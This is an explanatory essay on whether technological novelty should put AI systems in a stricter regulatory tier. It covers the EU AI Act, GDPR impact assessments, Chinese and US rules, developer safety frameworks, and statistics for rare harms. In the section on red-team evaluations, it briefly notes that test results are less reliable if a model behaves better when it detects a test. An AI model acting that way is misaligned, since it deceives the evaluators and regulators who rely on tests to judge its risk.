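# Should technological novelty by itself raise the regulatory risk tier of AI systems?

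## What it means for novelty to raise a risk tier

Governments that regulate AI often sort systems into risk tiers, legal classes that determine how strict the rules for a system are. A system usually goes into a stricter tier because it could do more harm or is more likely to do harm. Some laws for other products, such as medical devices and foods, also put a product in a stricter tier because it is new. The question is whether AI law should do the same.

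A bank could use either of two systems to decide on loans. One is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, which the bank has run for fifteen years. The other, which the bank finished last month, uses a language model to read the applicant's bank statements. Suppose careful assessors estimate that each system makes one wrongful refusal in every 10,000 decisions, with the same damage to the person refused. Should the language-model system face stricter rules just because it is new?

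If the newer system made more mistakes than the formula, or worse ones, those mistakes could justify a higher risk tier regardless of the system's age. The dispute is about whether novelty should raise the tier when the estimated likelihood and severity of harm are equal.

### What a risk tier does

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the best-known law built on tiers. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* gives its principle as "the higher the risk, the stricter the rules." The European Commission describes four levels:

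| Tier | Examples | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work, "nudification" apps | Nothing short of a ban |
| High risk | Credit scoring, CV sorting, exam scoring, AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery | Risk assessment, good data, logging, documentation, human oversight and robustness, all before sale |
| Transparency (or limited) risk | Chatbots, deep fakes | Telling people that they face a machine or machine-made content |
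| Minimal risk | Spam filters, video games | No duties under the Act |

Most AI systems used in the EU are in the bottom row. The table covers only AI systems because general-purpose models have their own rules, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur points out.

A system's risk tier depends mainly on its use. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list, so a credit scorer is high-risk whether it is new or old. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026), reads the bans as precautionary because they stop a practice before the harm appears and without scientific certainty about it. But this precaution is based on how grave the harm could be, so a social scoring system that had been in use for decades would also be banned.

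A system's age does matter in two places at the edges of the Act, one of which is the definition of an AI system. In its guidelines on that definition, the Commission suggests that a system "used in consolidated manner for many years" may do no more than basic data processing, which would put it outside the Act. *AI Act AI system definition and insurance* quotes the same guidelines naming linear and logistic regression among the well-established methods. The bank could try to argue on this basis that its old formula is not AI, which would leave only the language model with high-risk duties. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, calls the reasoning bizarre and holds that length of use should be irrelevant. The ICCL is right about the definition, since years of use cannot change what a method technically does. Years of use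 could still be relevant to how safe a system is, but only if somebody counted the harms during that time, and the quoted passage does not require such a count.

The other place is the transitional rule in Article 111. High-risk duties for uses such as credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027. A private bank that puts a scorer into service in November 2027 doesn't have to meet them until it significantly changes the design, while a bank that starts using an identical scorer in January 2028 has to meet them from the first day. So two systems of equal risk can face different duties solely because of when they entered service. The reasons given in the recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, have little to do with danger. They are legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for systems already in use.

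### Hazard, risk, uncertainty and track record

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes writers on AI for often using "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably. Safety engineers distinguish between the two. A hazard is a potential source of harm, a definition that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) applies to frontier AI. The language model's tendency to misread irregular income is a hazard. Risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, given who is exposed and how. Article 3 of the AI Act defines risk similarly, as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The same misreading carries almost no risk in a budgeting app that nobody relies on, but a good deal of risk in a bank's decisions on thousands of mortgages.

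A technology's track record consists of how much use has been observed and what harms were recorded during that use. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to gather information on both. They must run "post-market monitoring", which means collecting and reviewing experience from use, and report "serious incidents", which include deaths, serious damage to property or the environment, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. When a system has hardly any users, a lack of recorded incidents is easy to mistake for evidence that it is safe.

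The two loan scorers differ in how uncertain their error rates are. In an invented example, the old formula has made ten million decisions, and the bank has traced 1,000 wrongful refusals. The language model has made 10,000 decisions in a trial, with one wrongful refusal. Both rates are 1 in 10,000, but the standard 95% interval is about 0.94 to 1.06 per 10,000 for the old formula and about 0.03 to 5.6 per 10,000 for the language model. The language model's true error rate could therefore be a small fraction of the old formula's or more than five times as high.

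That interval covers the manageable kind of uncertainty. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), notes that some uncertainties about future harm can be measured and managed while others are unknown, a distinction that goes back to the economist Frank Knight, who wrote in 1921 of "unmeasurable uncertainty". The trial counted wrongful refusals because the bank thought of them, but it did not measure harms that nobody listed. Applicants might, for example, learn to put phrases in their payment descriptions that sway the model, and no statistical interval covers this. For the most advanced systems, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls it unclear which hazardous events an assessor should identify.

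So two systems can have the same estimated risk even though one estimate is much more reliable than the other. Much of the argument about novelty is about whether that difference should affect the tier. But a newer system is not always the more uncertain one. If the bank had never checked its old formula for wrongful refusals, fifteen years of use would have taught it very little about them, and a new system tested in a large, well-designed trial could be better understood.

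### Four things people call new

Novelty is a lack of relevant prior experience with a technology, capability or use. It is always relative, and people judge it against at least four different baselines.

A technology is new to the world when nobody has experience with it. The *Oslo Manual* (2018), the OECD's guide to measuring innovation, separates products that are new to the world from those that are new only to a firm or its market. It warns that firms find it hard to tell whether a product is new to the world, unless the product rests on patents rigorously screened for global novelty.

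A technology can also be new only to the regulator or evaluator who has to judge it. The *Oslo Manual* describes a commercial parallel, in which a local novelty merely imitates what firms already sell elsewhere. This kind of newness is the easiest to overcome. If banks in another country have run language-model scorers for three years, a regulator can ask for their records and only has to judge whether the borrowers and lending rules are similar enough for those records to apply. When a technology is new to the world, no such records exist, and the experience has to come from tests or use.

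A known technology can also be novel because it is put to a new use. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (2015), a review of how researchers define that phrase, illustrates this with the history of wireless communication. Wireless began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves. It was then used to communicate with lighthouses that telegraph wires could not reach, then to carry voices and broadcasts, and later to carry data over Wi-Fi. It looked radically new in each domain, although the underlying technology had existed since the laboratory. A rule in the AI Act fits this pattern. Changing the purpose for which a provider had a high-risk system assessed counts as a "substantial modification" if the change was not foreseen in the original assessment.

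The last case is a known result reached by a new process. The same review observes that novelty may lie in a technology's method or in its function, and contrasts combustion-engine cars with electric ones. The *Oslo Manual* gives the example of a firm that uses gene editing to develop plant varieties that already exist. The product in such cases is familiar, so a regulator would see something new only by looking at the process.

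A system can be new in one sense and old in another. The bank's new scorer uses a new process to produce an old result, a loan decision. Language models are not new, but using them to read bank statements and decide on credit may be, or it may be new only to this bank's regulator. If the bank starts using its fifteen-year-old loan formula on job applications, the formula is still old, but its record with borrowers is little evidence of whether it treats job applicants fairly. A rule that imposes duties on "new AI systems" without specifying what they are new compared with could cover either system or neither.

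### Three things the law can do with novelty

The most direct legal effect of novelty is to put the new scorer in a stricter tier than its estimated risk alone would, and it stays there until a legislator or regulator moves it.

A provisional tier also starts strict, but evidence can lower it. AI companies have done something similar with their own safeguards. According to the AI Governance Tracker's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, several developers in 2025 could not rule out that their models would help novices develop bioweapons, so they released the models with heightened safeguards as a precaution. They were responding to a specific hazard rather than to novelty by itself, but the case shows how missing evidence can lead to stricter treatment. A law that worked this way would have to state what evidence lowers the tier and who must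 produce it, because otherwise a provisional tier can easily become permanent.

The mildest effect is a scrutiny trigger, where novelty obliges someone to test or review the system and the tier depends on the findings. European data-protection law already works roughly like this. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a review of the dangers to people's rights, before any processing of personal data that is likely to be high-risk, and it specifically mentions "new technologies". In the UK, the ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?* requires an assessment for innovative technology, including AI, only when there is a second warning sign, such as sensitive data or the scoring of individuals. The loan scorer would meet both conditions. The ICO is explicit that being on its list of processing that needs an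 assessment does not make processing high-risk; the assessment determines that. The technology must be new to the world at large, not just to the organisation, though an existing technology used in a new way can also count.

The EU's data-protection authorities seem content to keep novelty in this role. Their joint board, the EDPB, adopted a standard template for these assessments in March 2026 and put it out for public consultation. The template still includes the use of "new technological or organisational solutions" as one of its tick-box reasons for doing an assessment.

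The three effects differ most clearly when a new system turns out to be harmless. Under a higher tier, its provider keeps the extra duties. A provisional tier would be lowered, and a scrutiny trigger would have required only a review. The relative advantages change if evidence about the system's risk never becomes available, because a provisional tier then stays strict, while a trigger leaves the system in the tier based on its uncertain risk estimate.

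### Where the positions part

Three answers to the opening question compete.

- **Novelty should raise the tier.** A lack of experience is a reason for stricter duties in its own right, because the estimates for a new system deserve less trust.
- **Novelty is a bias.** Tiers should follow likelihood and severity alone, and a rule that adds duties for newness protects older systems that may be just as harmful.
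- **Novelty should trigger testing and no more.** Newness is a good reason to look harder, but only what the tests find should move the tier.

A provisional tier falls between the first and third answers. Like the third, it gives weight to evidence, but it imposes the stricter duties before any evidence is available.

The right answer depends partly on values, such as how much delay a society will accept to avoid a rare disaster. It also depends on four questions that evidence can help answer. The first is whether people overrate the risks of new things. If they do, some of the pressure for stricter tiers comes from unfamiliarity, and legislators should discount it. The second is whether new technologies do more harm than old ones for the same amount of use. This could be true even if people overrate the risks.

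The third question is what happened where the law has used novelty, as it has for medical devices, modified crops, novel foods and nanomaterials. Those cases can show whether the stricter treatment caught real hazards, what burdens it imposed, and whether products ever left the higher class once experience with them had built up. The fourth is whether an evaluator can measure the novelty of an AI capability. All three legal effects, including the scrutiny trigger, need some test of what counts as new, but a wrong answer does more harm under some than under others. If an evaluator wrongly calls a system new, the result under a trigger is an unnecessary test, whereas a tier rule could hold the system in the wrong class for years.

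## How AI laws and company policies treat new capabilities

No major AI law in the EU, China or the United States puts a system in a stricter tier just because it is new. Several laws have criteria close to novelty, but in most of them, meeting the criteria leads to a review or a published report. The main exception is the EU's class for the most advanced general-purpose models, where a model's tier depends on how it compares with other models.

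| Rule | What sets it off | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, list of high-risk uses | Risk equal to that of listed uses; novelty is not a criterion | Higher tier |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Capabilities level with or beyond the most advanced models | Higher tier, provisional where regulators presume it from computing power |
| EU Code of Practice | A model riskier than one already assessed, or too different to compare | Deeper review within the same tier |
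| GDPR, Article 35 | New technology, usually with a second warning sign | Review |
| Chinese internet rules | New technology or functions that could sway public opinion | Review |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | Published report |

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Article 7 of the AI Act lets the European Commission add a use to the high-risk list without new legislation if the use falls within an area already on the list, such as employment, and is at least as risky as the uses already there. When it judges that risk, the Commission must weigh eleven criteria, which don't include novelty but do include how autonomously the system acts, whether people can opt out and whether the harm is reversible.

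Two of the criteria are how much people have used the system or are likely to use it, and whether its use has already caused harm or raised significant concerns. A new system has little past use and few recorded harms, so these criteria make listing it less likely, if anything. The Commission can still look ahead by considering likely use and documented concerns.

If a use is so new that it fits none of the listed areas, the Commission cannot add it to the list, and the EU's legislators would have to amend the Act themselves. They amended it in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change Article 7, but it banned "nudification" systems from 2 December 2026, placing them in the Act's strictest tier. The recitals justify the ban by the severity of the harm and the "widespread use" of these systems.

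The same regulation mentions novelty in two other places, and neither raises a system's risk tier. It creates a category of "emerging AI technologies", which includes AI agents. Bodies that apply for official designation to check high-risk systems before sale must state which categories they cover, so a novel system may need a different assessor. The regulation also revises the rules for regulatory sandboxes, where companies with "innovative AI systems" can get help from the regulator and test the systems under supervision for a limited time before selling them.

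### Systemic risk and the moving frontier

General-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other firms build into their products, have their own tiers. The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk". Article 51 places a model there if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

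Under Recital 111 of the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This works partly as a novelty test, because a model that exceeds all earlier ones can do things that nobody has experience with in use. According to the same recital, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market.

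This class only partly overlaps with novelty, though. A model that matches last month's most advanced model also qualifies, even though its capabilities are no longer new. A small model with an unprecedented skill in one narrow field could fall short of the most advanced models overall and stay outside the class, unless the Commission designated it.

Read literally, a definition tied to the frontier would also let a model drop out of the class once rivals had far surpassed it, even if nobody had shown that it was safe. A model that led the field in January could fall outside the definition by December without any change in its capabilities. One argument for allowing this is that strict duties on a weaker model achieve less when stronger ones are widely available, but a model that could help someone build a weapon in January could still do so in December.

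It is hard to predict how the Commission would treat such a model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission has broad leeway in deciding which models count as the most advanced, because it expects the standard to evolve.

### The compute presumption

Capabilities are hard to measure before release, so the Act uses training computation as a stand-in. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). The count covers pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning.

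A fixed compute threshold can give different results from a comparison with the frontier. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. GPT-4 is therefore above the threshold, although it is now far behind the leading models. A developer with a new, more efficient method might match those models using 8 × 10^24 operations. The presumption would not apply to that model, even though its methods would be less familiar than GPT-4's, so a regulator would have to establish its capabilities some other way.

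Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The Digital Omnibus did not amend the articles on systemic risk, and the threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

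If the threshold stayed fixed, the class would gradually expand to cover all large models, regardless of how much experience people had with them. Raising it would limit the class to models near the frontier and exempt older models from the presumption, without any finding that they are safe.

The presumption creates a provisional tier because a provider can rebut it, but doing so is difficult. According to Technology's Legal Edge, the provider must clearly demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, which can mean showing that various emergent properties have not appeared and will not appear. Showing that safeguards reduce the risk is not enough. A long period of harmless use would be relevant evidence, but it could hardly prove that no dangerous property will ever emerge.

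The Commission can also place a model in the class by individual decision, and some of the criteria relate more to popularity than to novelty. They include the number of end-users and the model's market impact, which the Act presumes to be high once the model is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU (annex reproduced by Mishcon de Reya). A model could therefore enter the class after years on the market because many businesses had adopted it. Its provider can later ask the Commission to reassess the decision.

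### Lighter duties for models similar to an assessed one

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed use of novelty in EU AI policy. It sets out how providers of systemic-risk models can meet their duties. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. The Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter.

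Signatories must assess every systemic-risk model before release. But they can skip some of the work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, meaning one that has normally been through the full assessment already. Three conditions apply:

- The developer, having looked for risks, foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm in question.
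- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards could foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *The EU Code of Practice*, gives the example of a developer that trains three models at once, such as Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. The developer would show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and could then rely on that work for Sonnet if Sonnet had similar safeguards.

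A model that passes this comparison doesn't need independent outside evaluators before release. Its developer also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access for monitoring after release, publish a summary of the safety report or send the EU's AI Office an update every six months. The developer still has to identify the model's risks and justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office. Novelty therefore determines how deep the review goes, but the model stays in the systemic-risk class either way.

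The comparison is made separately for each risk. Suppose a developer's next model can operate a web browser, which opens a new route to cyberattacks. The developer would lose the relief from outside evaluation for cyber risk but might keep it for biological weapons, if the browser made no difference there. This is more precise than calling a whole model new or old. It also makes the rule depend on how well the developer anticipates dangers, because a danger that nobody foresees does not count as a difference.

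Samwald and colleagues guard against some of this uncertainty by requiring developers to include a safety margin for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, perhaps because new evidence shows it is dangerous, the developer has six months to find another reference or do all the work it skipped.

The rule is open to criticism because any model on the market before the Code's publication on 10 July 2025 can serve as a reference without having been assessed under the Code, as long as the developer knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The rule accepts a model's age in place of an assessment, much as the Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI did. The practical effect shrinks over time, because a new frontier model will score well above anything from mid-2025 and so will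 not count as similar.

The other problem is that a developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes it has for its own models. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models at the time of publication. If a start-up now builds a model no more capable than o3, it generally can't use o3 as its reference because it lacks that knowledge, whereas OpenAI could. Two equally capable models can therefore face different amounts of testing if only one of their developers knows a suitable reference model in enough detail.

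The Code also requires developers to tell the AI Office about novel architectures that materially improve the state of the art, and about evidence pointing to novel ways of making models more capable. They must run open-ended tests designed to find unexpected behaviour. Developers do not have to protect a model against theft if anyone can already download a more capable one, so a model can become exempt as openly available models improve.

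### New technologies in data-protection law

Article 35 of the GDPR mentions "new technologies" as a pointer to high risk, and the EU's data-protection authorities turned this into a practical test in 2017 guidelines. They listed nine warning signs, including innovative use of technology, and advised that two are usually enough to require an impact assessment. They included innovation because the personal and social consequences of a new technology may be unknown. The other signs include scoring people, automated decisions with serious effects, sensitive data, large-scale processing and vulnerable people.

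Novelty often makes no difference under this test. The bank's new loan scorer already rates people and makes decisions that matter to them, so it would need an assessment even if the technology were decades old. Novelty changes the result only when there is exactly one other warning sign. This might happen when an employer installs an unfamiliar kind of entry system, because the authorities treat employees as vulnerable in relation to their employer.

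If the assessment shows a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, Article 36 requires it to consult the data-protection authority before starting.

### China's security assessments

Since December 2017, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required providers of internet news services to carry out a security assessment when they adopt new technologies, or add functions that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. The provider assesses itself first and then submits the results to the authorities.

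A 2018 regulation extended the approach from news to other online services with the same potential influence. In 2022, the regulator applied it to new products, applications and functions in its rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes and similar generated content. The 2023 measures on generative AI also require a security assessment, but the only stated condition is that a service could influence opinion or mobilise people. The regulator has consistently treated influence over the public as the hazard, while its emphasis on newness has varied.

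### Frontier models in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

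California's law requires a report for a new frontier model even if it performs worse than its predecessor, because the law doesn't compare the two. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that bring it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws let developers decide on safeguards, so a new model brings disclosure duties without moving to a higher tier.

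Three proposals in Congress would go further, though none is law. In "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026), the news outlet Transformer reports that all three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. That is closer to US medical-device law, which puts a new type of device in the highest class by default. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the government block a dangerous model without setting binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would come closer to regulating novelty than a fixed compute threshold does, because it would apply to the size of the step from one model to the next.

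### What AI companies count as new

AI companies have had to decide how different a model must be before they test it again. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. Signs of this included a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The February 2026 version of the policy is instead built around risk reports every three to six months. In its first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate models again after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

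All of these are scrutiny triggers, since the test results determine which safeguards follow. The calendar-based triggers have an advantage over the comparisons because they also catch changes that effective compute doesn't measure, such as users finding a new way to combine a model with other software.

OpenAI instead uses novelty to choose which dangers it tracks. Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a tracked harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is net new if people could not cause it at the same scale or cost with the tools that existed before frontier AI. The framework gives 2021 as an example of the baseline. Fixing the baseline in the past avoids the problem with the EU's moving comparison. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would still count as adding a new danger, even if many rival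 models could already do the same.

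## The case for raising the tier of new technology

Supporters of stricter rules for new technology argue that regulators know less about it, that some of its possible harms may be irreversible, and that the evidence may come too late to act on. They therefore think the law should start strict and relax as experience builds up. Their argument does not depend on new technology being more dangerous than old technology.

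### The precautionary principle

The best-known legal version of this argument is the precautionary principle. An often-quoted wording, from the 1992 United Nations conference that produced the Rio Declaration, bars governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage from using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Precautionary Principles*). The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists, is stronger. *Revolution or passing fashion?* (Pellizzoni, 2008) points out that it covers any threat to health or the environment, leaves out cost-effectiveness and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the technology.

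Neither version requires the technology to be new. A pesticide that farmers have sprayed for fifty years can still pose a serious and uncertain threat. The link with newness comes mainly from laws that require approval before sale, such as the US rules of the 1970s for new pesticides and chemicals. Vogel (2003) counts these laws as precautionary in *The Politics of Risk Regulation in Europe and the United States*. He also observes that American and European regulators apply caution more readily to new products than to existing ones, partly because restricting existing products has more visible economic costs. This helps explain why regulators treat new products more cautiously, but it doesn't show that they should.

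The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because all of them carry some risk. Pellizzoni replies that critics are too quick to call caution irrational. A lack of evidence of harm does not show that a technology is safe, and people who would be harmed by a missed danger have good reason to fear that error more than a company does.

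Sunstein's objection is weaker against the Rio wording, which covers only grave threats and cost-effective measures. But Rio also requires some sign of a threat, and novelty alone is not one. Defenders of a stricter tier based on novelty alone therefore have to show that a lack of experience with a technology matters even when nobody has identified a particular danger.

### What a clean record can rule out

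Statistics gives them a good starting point. Suppose people have used a system n times without harm. If its true rate of harm is p and the uses are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who read about operations with no complications. After 300 uses without harm, a regulator can exclude only rates of harm above 1%. Excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 uses without harm. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators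 already require this calculation for side effects that did not appear in trials.

There are few observations of a new system, so the upper bound on its estimated risk is high even if the system is safe. Regulators cannot yet tell a very safe new system from a moderately dangerous one, but they could with a long and well-kept record.

The rule of three uses only the record, though, and a regulator usually knows more than that. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much other knowledge can matter. Their example is a contrast agent, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three puts its upper bound at 1.8%, twelve times the standard agent's rate.

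Winkler and colleagues then suppose that doctors have reason to expect the two agents to behave similarly. Before seeing any data, the doctors expect the new agent's average rate to equal the old one's, and are 95% sure that it is no more than five times as high. With the same 167 patients, the upper bound falls to 0.11%.

A missing track record matters much less when a new product closely resembles a familiar one. The EU's Code of Practice applies the same idea by letting developers do less work on a model that resembles one already assessed. But somebody has to judge the resemblance before there are data on the new product, and with a truly unfamiliar system there may be no good basis for doing so.

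### What testing can supply before release

Regulators can also get evidence by testing a system before people use it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that responds harmfully 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of answering 299 test prompts without a harmful response. For the same assurance at a rate of 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 prompts.

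Skilled attackers can test whether a model is dangerous faster than ordinary prompting can. In Kaur's illustration, a team of experts would elicit harmful behaviour from 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. That attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts used to distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 from half that rate. The calculation only works if the evaluators know how often their method succeeds against each kind of model, and the result would be less reliable if the model behaves better when it detects a test.

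Testing can also help estimate the chance of kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic method in 1953. It counts the kinds of event that have occurred exactly once. If 1,000 test runs produced ten kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next run shows an entirely new kind is roughly 10 in 1,000. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, develop a related method that puts an upper bound on this chance. A developer can check the bound after every run and stop testing once it is low enough, and the statistical guarantee still holds. On a set of real coding-agent sessions, the method gave tighter bounds than the simpler methods they compared it with.

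This answers much of the worry about unknown dangers, but it has limits. The test tasks must resemble real use, or differ from it in a known way, and the testers must be able to recognise a failure. The bound also covers only how often new failures occur, not how bad they are. Finally, tests on earlier applications would miss problems that start only after release. For example, applicants could learn to sway the bank's new loan scorer through their payment descriptions.

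Real use therefore still has an advantage over tests. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real users and found that the test prompts resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that real attackers may write prompts closer to the test sets. But unless there is reason to think that the tests match real use, finding no harm in testing does not establish an upper limit on harm after release.

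The number of trials can also mislead, because the rule of three assumes that trials are independent. Test prompts often come in families of small variations on one template. With 25 prompts in each family and a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, 1,000 prompts provide about as much information as 294 independent ones. Similarly, if one model makes 10,000 loan decisions in a month of economic growth, all of them come from the same weights under the same conditions, and a flaw that appears only in a recession would not show up in any of them. A record of working in both good and bad years provides evidence that a new system cannot get from more trials alone.

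### Equal averages, unequal uncertainty

As with the bank's two loan scorers, a regulator may estimate the same rate of harm for two systems but be less sure of one estimate. Statisticians often describe such beliefs with a beta distribution. Winkler and colleagues explain that Beta(a, b) is equivalent to having seen a harms in a + b uses. The regulator's belief would be Beta(1, 99) for a little-known system with one harm in 100 uses, and Beta(10, 990) for a better-known one with ten harms in 1,000.

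Both systems have an average rate of 1%. But the 95th percentile, the rate that the regulator is 95% sure the system does not exceed, is about 3.0% for the little-known system and 1.6% for the better-known one. A law that sets tiers by expected harm puts both in the same tier. A law that assigned every system with a 95th percentile above 2% to the strict tier would put only the little-known system there.

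Whether the law should use the cautious figure depends on how damage grows with the number of harms. Suppose each system will make a million decisions, and the regulator expects 10,000 harms from each. If every harm is equally bad and someone can compensate the victims, the extra uncertainty about the little-known system does not change the expected damage. But if the compensation fund can pay for only 20,000 victims, the chance that it runs out is about 13.5% for the little-known system and about 0.5% for the better-known one. The most defensible reason to treat the two systems differently is that greater uncertainty raises the expected damage when very large totals are disproportionately harmful.

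However, a rule based on the cautious figure, the 95th percentile, would put the safer system in the stricter tier more often than not. The little-known system has about a 61% chance of being the safer of the two, because most of its distribution lies below 1% and a long tail pulls up the average. Defenders of the rule have to accept this in exchange for protection against the tail.

Winkler and colleagues warn that using cautious figures in later decisions can also backfire. One of them had a newborn daughter who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening programme that had until then recorded about 13,000 correct negatives. If the doctors had used the rule of three as a cautious estimate of false positives, they would have put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%. A best estimate based on all the available information put it at 5.3%. The high estimate of testing errors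 would have made the baby look healthier than the evidence justified. A regulator could make a similar mistake by using a worst-case figure for a new product and an average for the old one it would replace.

Assessors have probably also overlooked more hazards in an unfamiliar system than in a familiar one. If so, they should raise their risk estimate to allow for those hazards. The system would then belong in a higher tier because of its estimated risk, and the regulator should not count its novelty again.

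### Control that comes too late

The case for a higher tier concerns both what regulators know and what they can still change. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued that people can control a technology easily in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). This is now known as the Collingridge dilemma.

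Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, engineers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today everybody knows the harms, but so much else depends on cars that change is difficult.

One reason to begin with a strict rule for new technology is that relaxing it later may be easier than imposing one on an established industry. A bank can switch off a new loan scorer after a month without much trouble, but after five years it may have let its loan officers go and built its other systems around the scorer, and it will resist any rule that would force it to start again.

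The strength of this reason depends on whether harm can be stopped. Suppose a product has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 10 and a 10% chance of bringing a loss of 100. For simplicity, suppose also that a test costing 2 always reveals which it will bring.

| Choice | Result if safe | Result if harmful | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release now, when nobody can stop the harm | 10 | −100 | −1 |
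| Test first, and release only if safe | 8 | −2 | 7 |
| Release now, when someone can stop the harm early | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |

When nobody can stop the harm, testing before release turns an expected loss of 1 into an expected gain of 7. If someone can stop the harm at a loss of 5, releasing immediately is better than testing first, and the same is true for any loss below 20.

If the test missed half of the harmful products, testing first would be worth only 2, and if it caught fewer than 30% of them, it would be better not to release the product at all. The calculation does not include the product's age. Testing is worthwhile because the loss is permanent and the test can reveal it in advance.

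Collingridge recommended decisions that are easy to correct, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. Genus and Stirling list other strategies of his, such as keeping options open, and note that many small units allow more flexibility than a few very large ones. Under this approach, a law would be strictest with technologies that are hard to change or abandon once adopted.

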